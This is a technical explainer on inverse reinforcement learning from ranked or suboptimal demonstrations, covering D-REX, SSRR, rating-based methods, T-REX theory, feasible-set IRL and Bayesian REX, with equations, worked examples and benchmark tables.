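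If the clone would have acted optimally, the noisy policy makes a mistake only when a random action replaces the right one and turns out to be wrong. This has probability $\varepsilon(|A|-1)/|A|$. If the clone would have made a mistake, the noisy policy makes one either because the clone's action stands, with probability $1-\varepsilon$, or because the random replacement is also wrong. Weighting the two cases by β and 1 − β gives

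$$p_\varepsilon = (1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\frac{|A|-1}{|A|} \approx 1 - \beta(1-\varepsilon)$$

where the approximation holds for a large number of actions. Over a run of $T$ steps, the expected number of suboptimal actions is therefore

$$T\,(1-\beta(1-\varepsilon))$$

In a run of 1,000 steps, a clone that acts optimally 60% of the time is expected to make 400 mistakes without noise, 700 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 at ε = 1. In long runs, the actual count is very likely to be close to the expected one, so ordering runs by noise level will almost always order them correctly by number of mistakes if the levels are well separated.

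The first assumption matters because the exact formula has slope $\beta - 1/|A|$ in ε, so noise adds mistakes only if the clone picks the optimal action more often than a random policy would.

But the number of mistakes doesn't determine the return, because one wrong move can end a game while a hundred others have no effect. Brown and colleagues therefore also measured the clones' true returns at different noise levels in Hopper, HalfCheetah and seven Atari games, and found that the average return fell almost steadily as noise increased.

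### D-REX results

The table shows the D-REX policy's average true return for the best of three training seeds. The last column repeats the scores from the survival reward.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,167.9 | 2,072.0 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 972.9 | not tested |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220.0 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
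| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801.0 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, including Hopper by 77% and HalfCheetah by 418%. In Pong, it learned a losing policy from a demonstrator that won on average. It beat the survival reward in every game except Pong, so it had learned more than how to stay alive.

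The final policy's scores were also fairly consistent. In five games, the worst of its 20 test runs outscored the demonstrator's best. In Enduro, for example, its worst run scored 152, while the best demonstration scored 134. Its scores were much less consistent in Hopper, where they averaged 2,072 with a standard deviation of 1,574.

A true ranking still seems to help. T-REX learned from worse demonstrations than D-REX in all seven games that both papers tested, but it scored higher in four, including Breakout (221.3 against 94.7) and Enduro (586.8 against 247.9). The two papers used different numbers of demonstrations and somewhat different settings, so the comparison is rough.

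D-REX also needed extra runs on Atari, because its learned rewards often gave a small positive amount just for staying alive, and some policies stayed at the start screen to collect it. The researchers fixed this by adding four runs in which the player did nothing and ranking them below all the others. They acknowledge that this builds in some knowledge of the task, since doing nothing might be the best policy in a very risky task.

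### How much worse does noise make a run?

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but ignores the distances between them. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) shows that if three runs have increasing noise levels and the returns of the first and last are fixed, the loss is lowest when the middle return is exactly halfway between them. D-REX therefore assigns the same three returns to runs with 0%, 50% and 100% noise as to runs with 0%, 1% and 100% noise, although a run with 1% noise should be almost as good as a clean one.

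The proof assumes that the learner can set the three returns freely. In practice they are sums of rewards over states that the runs share, so a network can't set each return to whatever value would minimize the loss. The theorem identifies information that D-REX discards, but not how much worse the results are without it.

To measure how noise affects performance, Chen and colleagues added it to fully trained policies in five Atari games and five simulated-robot tasks. Performance typically followed an S-shaped curve whose position and steepness depended on the task and the policy. A sigmoid with four adjustable parameters fitted the measured returns with an average R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.812 for D-REX's assumption.

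Their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), first runs adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a policy together with a reward network that learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with AIRL's rough reward, and fits a sigmoid curve to those scores. Finally, it trains a new reward network so that each run's return matches the curve's value at that run's noise level. A variant called Noisy-AIRL also adds noise during the first stage to make the rough reward more reliable on noisy runs.

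The next table gives the correlation between the learned and true rewards on three simulated robots. Because SSRR changes both the source of the runs and the loss, the researchers tested each loss on each set of runs.

| Robot | Cloned runs, D-REX loss | Cloned runs, SSRR loss | Noisy-AIRL runs, D-REX loss | Noisy-AIRL runs, SSRR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
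| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

The new loss made little difference on the cloned runs that D-REX normally uses. On Hopper, nearly all of the improvement came from better runs. The loss mattered a great deal only on Ant, and only with the Noisy-AIRL runs. So the criticism based on the theorem is correct, but the quality of the clone was often the bigger problem.

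The Hopper result also casts some doubt on D-REX's 77% gain on that task. Chen and colleagues point out that if an episode ends when the robot falls, a constant reward of +1 correlates almost perfectly with the true reward. Because the hopper can't stand still, they argue, it will learn to hop forward just to avoid falling. They turned off this termination rule for their tests. The D-REX paper includes a +1 control only for Atari.

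Policies trained on SSRR's rewards scored 2,853 on HalfCheetah, 3,298 on Hopper and 3,944 on Ant, compared with 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185 for D-REX. Both methods beat the best demonstration on all three robots. For each method, the researchers used the one of five learned rewards that correlated best with the true reward, a choice that isn't available outside a benchmark. They also taught a real robot arm a topspin table tennis stroke from five mediocre demonstrations, and its successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrated ones.

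The assumption that noise always worsens performance has also drawn criticism. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, note that the damage depends on whether the noise hits a critical state, and that random actions produce only some kinds of bad run. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that in more complex domains, performance may not fall steadily as noise increases.

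One remedy is to check the automatic labels against other information about the task. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) trained robot boats to play capture the flag and ranked noisy runs as D-REX does. They discarded any pair in which the higher-ranked run had a lower score or a worse outcome. This filter removes the most obvious errors, but it requires a score, which D-REX was designed to do without. They also object to SSRR's sigmoid because fixing its shape in advance may bias the learned returns.

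### Ratings instead of rankings

A judge can also rate each demonstration separately, for example as bad, fair or good. If 12 demonstrations fall into three equal classes, the ratings order 48 of the 66 pairs and leave the 18 pairs within classes unordered. Unlike a ranking, ratings can also show that every demonstration was bad.

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared ratings with pairwise preferences in a study with 20 participants, who watched clips of simulated robots lasting one or two seconds. Participants gave about 14.0 ratings or 8.7 preferences per minute, and found rating less demanding. They got through more clips per minute when comparing, since each preference involves two clips. But 14 ratings split evenly between "good" and "bad" put 49 pairs in order, far more than 8.7 preferences do. Policies trained on ratings performed as well as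 or better than those trained on preferences.

More classes make the ratings more informative but harder to give consistently. When one of the researchers rated HalfCheetah clips, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. The method, called RbRL, is also flawed because its loss pulls the returns of all runs in a class towards the middle of that class's range, even if some runs were much better than others.

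*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) avoids this with a method called R4. At each training step, R4 picks one run from each class and ranks them by predicted return. The loss is the average squared difference between each run's predicted rank and its rating. If three runs have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Ordinary ranks change in sudden jumps, which gradient descent can't use, so R4 uses a smooth approximation.

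R4's solutions are guaranteed to be "complete and minimal", meaning that the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that give every run in a higher class a higher return than every run in a lower class. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no errors, that the network can represent the judge's true reward function, and that the approximate ranks are accurate enough.

The guarantee concerns agreement with the ratings, so it doesn't help choose among reward functions that agree. If better runs always last longer, a reward of +1 per step is one of R4's solutions, and it also fits a T-REX ranking.

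R4 can still recover the right order from ratings with errors as long as better runs get higher ratings on average, because its expected loss is lowest when a run's predicted rank equals the average rating it would receive. To test this, Kharyal and colleagues moved a share of the ratings up or down by one class in a simulated pendulum task. R4 with 80% of its ratings altered did about as well as RbRL with 10%. The 80% figure is not comparable with the 15% that T-REX tolerated on Hopper, because moving a run by one class leaves most pairs in the right order.

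With simulated ratings collected during training, R4 reached higher final returns than RbRL and three preference-based methods in four of six tasks. R4 had the same number of queries as the preference-based methods, but its simulated judge used more than ten classes in each task, so one rating could carry much more information than one preference. Some of R4's advantage may come from these richer labels.

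The study also included eight human raters, who each chose their own number of classes, from 4 to 12. With 100 ratings per person, R4 averaged 1,410 on Hopper, compared with 724 for RbRL, and it also did better on an arm-reaching task. The study did not test T-REX's pairwise loss on the same ratings, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over RbRL could have been achieved by simply converting the ratings into pairs.

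## Why a ranking can take a learner past its demonstrator

In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues prove that a learner with an accurate enough reward function will outperform a poor enough demonstrator. They argue that rankings make the reward more accurate because they rule out wrong reward functions that fit good behaviour as well as the correct one does.

### A condition for beating the demonstrator

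Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy π under the true reward. Let $\pi^*$ be the best possible policy, $\hat\pi$ the learned one, and $J(D)$ the average return of the demonstrations. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The true reward in state $s$ is the learned reward plus an error $\epsilon(s)$, which has nothing to do with D-REX's noise level. By Theorem 1 of the D-REX paper, the learned policy beats the average demonstration if

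$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the policy error, the largest difference between the optimal and learned policies in the expected count of any one feature. $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest reward error in any state, and γ is the discount factor.

The proof shows that the learned policy's own shortfall can't exceed the right side. It splits that shortfall into a part from the features and a part from the reward errors:

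$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = w^T(\Phi_{\pi^*} - \Phi_{\hat\pi}) + E_{\pi^*} - E_{\hat\pi}$$

Here $E_\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of the errors in the states that π visits. The first term is at most $\epsilon_\Phi$, because the absolute weights add up to at most 1. The error at each step is at most $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ in size, and the discounts $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the two error sums differ by at most $2\|\epsilon\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. If the demonstrator's shortfall is larger than the sum of these two bounds, the learned policy must be better than the demonstrator.

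The policy error in the condition is small only if the learned policy already behaves much like the optimal one, and the theorem doesn't show that an accurate reward leads to such a policy. A small change to the proof removes the policy error when reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the learned reward. In that case, $\pi^*$ can't score higher than the learned policy on that reward, so the first term of the split is zero or negative, and the demonstrator's shortfall only has to exceed $2\|\epsilon\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$.

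Runs in the puddle room last ten moves without discounting, so 10 replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$. A demonstrator that drives through the puddle gets 4, while the best route gets 5, a shortfall of 1. A perfect planner is therefore certain to beat the demonstrator if the learned reward is off by less than 0.05 on every tile. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if the learned reward for water were −0.7, an error of 0.3, the robot would still drive around the puddle.

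Nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward, which determines the optimal return, the demonstrations' return and the error. The error term also covers every state, and a good fit to the ranking reveals little about states that no demonstration reached. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies learned rewards that have a low error on their data but lead to a policy far worse than the best one. The paper attributes this mainly to policy training, which moves the learner into situations that were rare in the data.

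Theorem 1 applies to a reward learned by any method, so the case for rankings depends on whether they reduce the reward error.

### What optimal behaviour can hide

Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, −100 and 0. An expert always picks a. A learned reward of 1 for a and 0 for the other two fits the expert's choices perfectly, but it gives b, which is disastrous, the same reward as c, which is harmless.

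This is Proposition 1 of the D-REX paper with numbers filled in. The proposition comes from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019). Castro wrote it in 2011, but a conference rejected it, and the paper stayed in Castro's email until Brown asked how to cite the proposition.

The mistake does no harm as long as action a keeps working. But suppose the environment changes and a now leads to the same place as b. The learner expects 0 from all three actions, so it has no reason to avoid a and b, which each lose 100. The ranking "a, then c, then b" prevents this by forcing the reward for c above the reward for b.

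The ranking still doesn't determine how bad b is, since a learned reward of −0.01 for b fits the ranking as well as −100 does. If a learner with the −0.01 reward had to choose between c and a gamble with a 90% chance of a's outcome and a 10% chance of b's, it would take the gamble, although the gamble's true expected reward is −9.1.

Castro and colleagues tested the idea in a 16-by-16 grid where even rows have higher rewards than odd rows, but the optimal policy doesn't reveal the difference. Their method, RankIRL, chooses the weights that put the widest gaps between ranks. They ranked the optimal policy first, then one that avoids odd rows, then two that avoid even rows. RankIRL learned to prefer even rows, and its policies had an advantage of at least 20% over those from Abbeel and Ng's method, which used only the expert's behaviour. However, the researchers designed the worse policies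 around the difference between even and odd rows. This gave the ranking exactly the information that the expert's behaviour lacked, which ordinary bad attempts might not provide.

### How comparisons narrow the possible rewards

With a linear reward, ranking trajectory $j$ above trajectory $i$ means that $w^T(\Phi_j - \Phi_i) > 0$. The weights that satisfy this condition form a half-space, which is the region on one side of a line through the origin, or of a plane if there are more than two features. A ranking doesn't fix the scale of the weights, so only their direction matters. With two features, the possible directions form a circle.

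The earlier example ranked three demonstrations from worst to best: A with 1 coin and 4 jumps, B with 3 coins and 3 jumps, and C with 4 coins and 5 jumps. The weight on coins is $w_c$ and the weight on jumps is $w_j$.

| Comparison | Condition | Directions left |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 360° |
| B over A | $2w_c - w_j > 0$ | 180° |
| C over B | $w_c + 2w_j > 0$ | 90° |
| C over A | $3w_c + w_j > 0$ | 90° |

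The last comparison rules out no further directions, because its condition is the sum of the other two. The remaining directions form a wedge between (2, −1), where the penalty for a jump is half the size of the reward for a coin, and (1, 2), where the reward for a jump is twice the reward for a coin.

The wedge also determines which runs the learner can conclude are better than C. Every reward in the wedge gives a run with 8 coins and 4 jumps a higher return than C, so the learner can conclude that this run is better even though nobody demonstrated it. It is less clear whether a run with 10 coins and no jumps is better than C. If only coins matter, it is far better, but with weights of (1, 2) its return is 10 and C's is 14.

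Adding a poor demonstration with 2 coins and 9 jumps, ranked below C, requires $2w_c - 4w_j > 0$. A jump is therefore worth less than half a coin, and the wedge shrinks to about 53°. Every remaining reward puts the run with 10 coins above C. The learner can now recognise a run better than any it has seen, because the bad demonstration showed that many jumps don't make up for missing coins.

In general, a ranking determines the result of a new comparison if the difference in feature counts between the two options is a sum of differences already in the ranking, each multiplied by zero or a positive number. Otherwise, the result depends on which of the rewards that fit the ranking is used.

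Proposition 2 of the D-REX paper uses the same geometry to compare a ranking with optimal behaviour. It measures ambiguity as the volume of the set of weight vectors of length at most 1 that fit the data. Knowing the optimal policy gives a comparison between that policy and every other one. A total ranking of all policies includes those comparisons and also compares the other policies with each other. Extra comparisons can't enlarge the set of weight vectors that fit, so the total ranking leaves no more ambiguity than the optimal policy does.

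This is true of a total ranking, which includes the optimal policy and every alternative to it, but a typical T-REX dataset doesn't contain one. A ranking of a few mediocre attempts can leave more ambiguity than one optimal demonstration. In the puddle room, ranking "through" above "detour" shows only that the value of water is above −4/3. The value could be −0.5, which would make driving through the puddle the best plan. A demonstration of the best route would have ruled that out.

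### Do seven comparisons remove 99% of the wrong rewards?

Brown and colleagues also estimate how quickly comparisons reduce ambiguity. If each one removes half of the wrong rewards that remain, then $k$ of them leave a fraction $1/2^k$, and removing $x$% takes

$$k = \log_2\left(\frac{1}{1-x/100}\right)$$

For 99%, this gives 6.6, so seven comparisons are enough. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) uses this result to argue that a tester needs only a logarithmic number of random preference questions to check whether a robot's reward function matches a person's.

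The proof assumes that each comparison is drawn at random from all pairs of possible trajectories and labeled correctly. It also assumes that the wrong reward functions left after the first few comparisons are as easy to rule out as the ones already eliminated. This second assumption is false in general, because a reward function close to the true one ranks very few pairs differently.

With two features and cuts in uniformly random directions, the effect is easy to calculate. A wrong reward at an angle of $\varphi$ degrees from the true one has a probability of $\varphi/180$ of being on the wrong side of a random cut. At 90° that is one half, but at 18° it is only one in ten. Writing $u$ for $\varphi/180$ and averaging over all angles, the fraction that survives $k$ cuts is

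$$\int_0^1 (1-u)^k \, du = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Seven cuts therefore leave 12.5% of the wrong rewards, compared with 0.8% under the halving formula, and removing 99% takes 99 cuts. The wrong rewards that remain tend to be close to the true reward, so these percentages understate the learner's progress.

With many features, the formula is more accurate, but a large reduction in volume can still leave the learner knowing very little about what to do. In 64 dimensions, nearly all directions are almost at right angles to the true one, so a random cut removes about half of them, and seven cuts remove about 99%. Yet the average remaining direction is still about 86° from the true one, where 90° would mean no relation at all.

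Choosing the comparisons makes it easier to halve the remaining hypotheses at each step. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) describes a method called query by committee, which requests labels for examples on which two randomly chosen hypotheses disagree. These examples tend to split the remaining hypotheses into parts of similar size. Under some assumptions, the method needs exponentially fewer labels than random selection.

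A fixed set of demonstrations allows neither random nor well-chosen comparisons. Brown acknowledges in the dissertation that sampling random constraints on the true reward is infeasible in practice. With twelve ranked demonstrations, the 11 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply the other 55, so comparing full runs constrains the reward weights in at most 11 directions.

Similar demonstrations may provide even fewer useful constraints. Suppose someone adds a run with 5 coins and 6 jumps to the original three and ranks it above C. Every reward in the 90° wedge already gives that run a higher return than C, so the comparison rules out none of them. If coins and jumps rise together in every recording, more recordings like these won't separate their effects. T-REX's snippets can add new constraints because two snippets may differ in ways the full runs don't, but their labels are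 less reliable. D-REX adds noise partly to get more varied runs.

### Bounding each demonstrator's shortfall

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) argue that the existing theory for ranked demonstrations is too weak because it gives conditions for improving on the demonstrator but doesn't guarantee that the learner recovers rewards under which the truly optimal policy is optimal. They also point out that some demonstrators can't be meaningfully ranked, such as two people who are equally good overall but skilled at different parts of a task.

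Their method replaces the ranking with a number for each demonstrator, an upper limit on how far that demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. Write $J_r$ for expected return under a candidate reward $r$, $\pi_k$ for demonstrator $k$'s policy and $b_k$ for the declared limit. The method keeps $r$ only if

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le b_k$$

for every demonstrator. The rewards that pass make up the *feasible reward set*, which can only shrink as demonstrators are added.

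This works in the puddle room, where the ranking failed. Suppose the dock is still worth 1 and dry floor 0, and someone declares that the puddle route is within 1 of the best return and the detour within 2. The dry route returns 5, so the best return is at least 5. The puddle route must therefore return at least 4. It returns $7 + 3w$, where $w$ is the value of water, so $w$ is at least −1. The detour returns 3, so no route, including the puddle route, can return more than 5, and $w$ is at most −2/3. The dry route, which nobody demonstrated, is optimal for every $w$ between these limits.

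The limits add information because "within 2 of the best" refers to the best possible return, while "worse than the puddle route" only compares two routes. The method depends on good limits. If the detour's limit were 3, water could be worth −0.5, which would make the puddle route look best. If the limit were 1.5, no value of water would fit.

Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about how far the truly optimal policy can fall short under any reward left in the set. Both assume that the declared limits don't exclude the true reward. The first guarantees a small shortfall if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a low average limit. The second doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator, but for every seriously wrong reward, at least one demonstrator's limit must be tight enough to rule it out, as the detour's limit did for −0.5.

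An earlier paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), showed that suboptimal experts with known limits can greatly shrink the set of compatible rewards, but it assumed that the learner also observes an optimal expert.

The method makes planning part of reward learning again, because the best possible return depends on the whole task. For small problems, a single linear program finds the reward and the value of each state together, which avoids solving the task separately for each candidate reward. However, this takes far more computation than comparing feature counts and requires a model of how actions change the state.

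### A case where correct comparisons mislead

Proposition 3.9 of the same paper shows that fitting a ranking can fail even where the feasible-set method succeeds. The proof uses a bandit (a task with one state and a single choice) with three actions, and only action 1 has any true reward.

| Demonstrators | Behaviour | True return |
|---|---|---|
| One best | Always action 1 | 1 |
| Two middling | Action 1 with a small probability, here 1%, otherwise action 2 | 0.01 |
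| One worst | Always action 3 | 0 |

The data contain three correct comparisons, which rank the best demonstrator and both middling ones above the worst. The learner must assign the three actions non-negative rewards that add up to 1. The T-REX loss is 1.69 under the true reward, but it falls to its minimum of 1.33 when action 2 gets all the reward, because action 2 helps with two comparisons and action 1 mainly with one. A policy trained on that reward always takes action 2 and earns no true reward, like the worst demonstrator. Kim and colleagues' method avoids this mistake because the best demonstrator has a declared limit of 0.

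The paper also proves a similar result for maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes demonstrators choose better actions more often. Enough bad demonstrators can outweigh one good one.

The bandit example is weaker evidence against T-REX than it first appears. Its dataset includes an optimal demonstrator, and the feasible-set method is given that demonstrator's optimality as input, while T-REX is not. The dataset also omits two comparisons that a full ranking would contain, those between the best demonstrator and the middling ones. When they are added, the reward function with the lowest loss assigns all the reward to action 1.

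But adding them doesn't always help. With one best, ten middling and ten worst demonstrators, a full ranking gives 100 comparisons of middling over worst, 10 of best over worst and 10 of best over middling. All 120 are correct, yet the reward function with the lowest loss again puts all the reward on action 2. It gets the 10 comparisons of best over middling wrong, but the loss is still lower because the learner is more confident about the 100 of middling over worst.

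This failure depends on the cap on total reward. Without the cap, rewards of 20, 10 and 0 would rank all 120 pairs correctly with a loss close to zero. T-REX has no such cap when it fits the ranking, although a strong penalty on large rewards or a short training run could have a similar effect. Bayesian REX fixes the scale of its weights, so the problem is more relevant there. Raising the confidence parameter β counteracts the problem. At β = 10, the best capped reward for the 120 comparisons favours action 1.

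### Tests of the feasible-set method

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that can shorten the route to a goal. In one test, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to an optimal demonstrator who knew all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal policy's return fell below the best possible return, both calculated under the learned reward, and averaged the gap over 20 random maps.

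| Test | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing skill | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing skill | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Different skills | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Different skills | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second test is more impressive because no demonstrator came close to optimal. However, a constant reward would get a perfect 0 on this measure, so a low score doesn't prove that the reward is useful for training a policy.

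The experiment also provides little evidence against rankings. The researchers left out the ranking-based method because, they said, it did worse than the other two methods and needs a strict order that their setup doesn't assume, but they gave no numbers for it. In the test with increasing skill, the demonstrators do have a natural order, so a comparison there would have been informative.

A second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers checked how often the trained model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. Their method did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32.3%, worse than the 50% expected from a constant reward.

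In both experiments, the researchers set every demonstrator's limit to 0.1 instead of measuring it. For users who don't know the limits, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. This monitoring requires an independent way to judge the results, which may be as hard to get as a ranking.

The method still needs a comparison, because a constant reward satisfies every constraint. To avoid choosing a constant reward, Kim and colleagues pick the feasible reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse. They also show how to add comparisons between demonstrators as further constraints, if someone can state by how much one outperforms another.

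## Sampling reward functions from a ranking: Bayesian REX

T-REX returns a single reward function, while Bayesian REX returns a large sample of them, with functions that fit the ranking better appearing more often. A user can train a policy on the average of the sample or on its most probable member, and can also check how much a given policy's estimated return varies across the sample.

Brown and colleagues replace the Bayesian IRL likelihood, which depends on optimal Q-values, with the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the preferences. For a linear reward with weights $w$ and a set $\mathcal{P}$ of pairs $(i,j)$ in which trajectory $j$ is better, the posterior is

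$$P(w \mid D, \mathcal{P}) \;\propto\; P(w) \prod_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}} \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\, w^T(\Phi_j-\Phi_i)}}$$

Evaluating a candidate therefore takes no planning. The preferences don't have to form a complete ranking, so a judge can skip pairs that are hard to compare. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), an earlier workshop version of the method, allows ties by entering the pair in both orders. The product of the two factors is then highest when the returns are equal.

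### The algorithm

1. Train a neural network that turns each state into an *embedding*, a list of 64 numbers written $\phi(s)$.
2. Freeze the network and define the reward as $w^T\phi(s)$, so that only the 64 weights in $w$ can still change.
3. Run every demonstration through the network once and add up the embeddings of its states. The totals are the demonstration's feature counts, Φ.
4. Start from a random weight vector of length 1.
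5. Propose new weights by adding a small random number to each weight and rescaling the vector to length 1.
6. Multiply the proposed weights by the stored feature counts to get each demonstration's return, and use the returns to calculate the posterior up to a constant.
7. Accept the proposal if its posterior is higher than that of the current weights. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two. After a rejection, record the current weights again.
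8. Repeat steps 5 to 7.

For the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues ran 200,000 steps with β = 1. They discarded the first 5,000 because these may still depend on the starting point, and kept every 20th step after that, leaving 9,750 weight vectors. The random numbers in step 5 had a standard deviation of 0.005, except in Seaquest, where it was 0.05.

Fixing the length of the weight vector excludes the all-zero reward.

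### One step worked by hand

In the earlier example, the ranking put demonstration C first, B second and A last. The differences in coins and jumps were (2, −1) for B over A, (3, 1) for C over A and (1, 2) for C over B. Suppose the sampler is at weights (1, 0), which reward only coins. The differences in return are 2, 3 and 1, and the likelihood is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-3}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} \approx 0.88 \times 0.95 \times 0.73 \approx 0.61$$

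Suppose the proposal is (0, 1), a much bigger move than the real sampler would make. The differences in return become −1, 1 and 2, and the likelihood is 0.27 × 0.73 × 0.88, or about 0.17. If the prior treats both rewards equally, the sampler accepts this move with probability 0.17/0.61, or about 0.28. It would always accept the reverse move, so a long chain spends about 3.5 times as many steps near (1, 0) as near (0, 1).

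The likelihood peaks at 0.66, at weights of about (0.95, 0.32), where a jump is worth a third of a coin. About 70% of the posterior lies in the 90° wedge of rewards that match all three comparisons. The other 30% is on rewards that contradict at least one, because at β = 1 a judge in this model sometimes makes mistakes when returns are close.

That tolerance disappears quickly as demonstrations get longer. If A, B and C each had ten times as many coins and jumps, every difference in return would be ten times as large. The likelihood would be almost 1 at (1, 0) and about 0.00005 at (0, 1), and the sampler would accept the move about once in 22,000 tries. The effect of a confidence of β = 1 therefore depends on the length of the runs and the size of the numbers in the embedding. Atari runs often last more than 1,000 steps. In tests on small grids, Brown and colleagues cut every demonstration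 off at 20 steps and set β to 50.

### Where the speed comes from

The pairwise likelihood removes reinforcement learning from the inner loop, and storing the feature counts removes the neural network from it as well.

Suppose the sampler could change every weight in the network, which has well over 100,000 of them. Each proposal would change the embedding too, so the learner would have to run every state of every demonstration through the network again. With $m$ demonstrations of $T$ steps, $N$ proposals and $|R_\theta|$ operations for one pass through the network, the cost is

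$$O(mTN|R_\theta|)$$

With a frozen embedding of $k$ numbers, the states go through the network only once, and each proposal needs only the product of $w$ with $m$ stored vectors:

$$O(mT|R_\theta| + mkN)$$

With 12 demonstrations and 64 features, each proposal takes 768 multiplications. The layer sizes in the paper imply that processing a single state takes roughly 5 million. If the demonstrations last 1,000 steps each, one pass through all of them takes about 60 billion multiplications, while the products for 100,000 proposals take 77 million in total. Drawing 100,000 reward functions therefore takes hardly more computation than evaluating one.

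Brown and colleagues report that sampling 100,000 reward functions from 66 preferences took about 5 minutes on a laptop without using its graphics processor. A single sample from standard Bayesian IRL would take more than 10 hours of reinforcement learning on a high-end graphics card. The 5 minutes don't include training the embedding or the final policy.

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the preference likelihood as the only existing solution to the inner-loop problem, but object that preferences aren't always available. Their alternative, AVRIL, needs only ordinary demonstrations, without preferences or access to the environment. It trains two networks together. One outputs a mean and a variance for the reward, and the other outputs Q-values for a policy. A penalty keeps the reward implied by the Q-values likely under the first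 network's distribution. Q-values are specific to one reward function, so a single set can't be correct for a whole distribution of rewards, and Chan and van der Schaar concede that this shortcut is theoretically suspect.

### The prior on the worst demonstration

Bayesian REX starts with every direction of the weight vector equally likely, except that the prior excludes any reward that gives the lowest-ranked demonstration a negative return. (The paper misprints this condition as requiring a negative exponential, which is impossible, but the intended meaning is clear from the text.) Brown and colleagues added the condition to help reinforcement learning find good policies. They argue that it only shifts the range of the learned returns and doesn't affect the comparison between candidates.

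That argument works if a constant can be added to the reward at every step without changing the comparisons. But the demonstrations differ in length, and the reward is a weighted sum of features that may not include a constant, with a weight vector of fixed length. In the coins example, the worst demonstration, A, has 1 coin and 4 jumps, so the prior requires $w_c + 4w_j \ge 0$. A reward of 1 for a coin and −0.4 for a jump ranks the demonstrations perfectly, giving A, B and C returns of −0.6, 1.8 and 2.0, but the prior excludes it. The wedge of rewards that fit the ranking shrinks from 90° to about 77°, and the excluded rewards are those that penalise jumping most.

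The prior also favours rewards that are positive on average, which can encourage a policy to prolong the game, though less strongly than T-REX's sigmoid does. Bayesian REX omits the sigmoid because Brown and colleagues got better scores by passing the predicted rewards to PPO unchanged.

### Training the embedding

The simplest way to get an embedding is to train a T-REX network and remove its last layer, as Brown and Niekum did in 2019. With only 12 demonstrations, such a network may keep whatever features happen to predict the ranking and drop other information that matters to the task. The 2020 version therefore adds four *self-supervised* tasks, whose correct answers come from the recordings rather than from human labels.

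| Task | Input | Prediction | Information it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics | Embeddings of two consecutive states | The action between them | Movement of the player |
| Forward dynamics | An embedding and an action | The next embedding, repeated for five steps | Short-term changes |
| Temporal distance | Embeddings of two states from one demonstration | The number of steps between them | Long-term progress |
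| Autoencoding | One embedding | The original screen images | Everything visible |

The fifth loss is the ranking loss from T-REX, computed on 60,000 pairs of snippets from the same 12 demonstrations. For Enduro, the researchers used 10,000 pairs of nearly complete runs instead. They summed the five losses, choosing the weights by trial so that no single loss would dominate.

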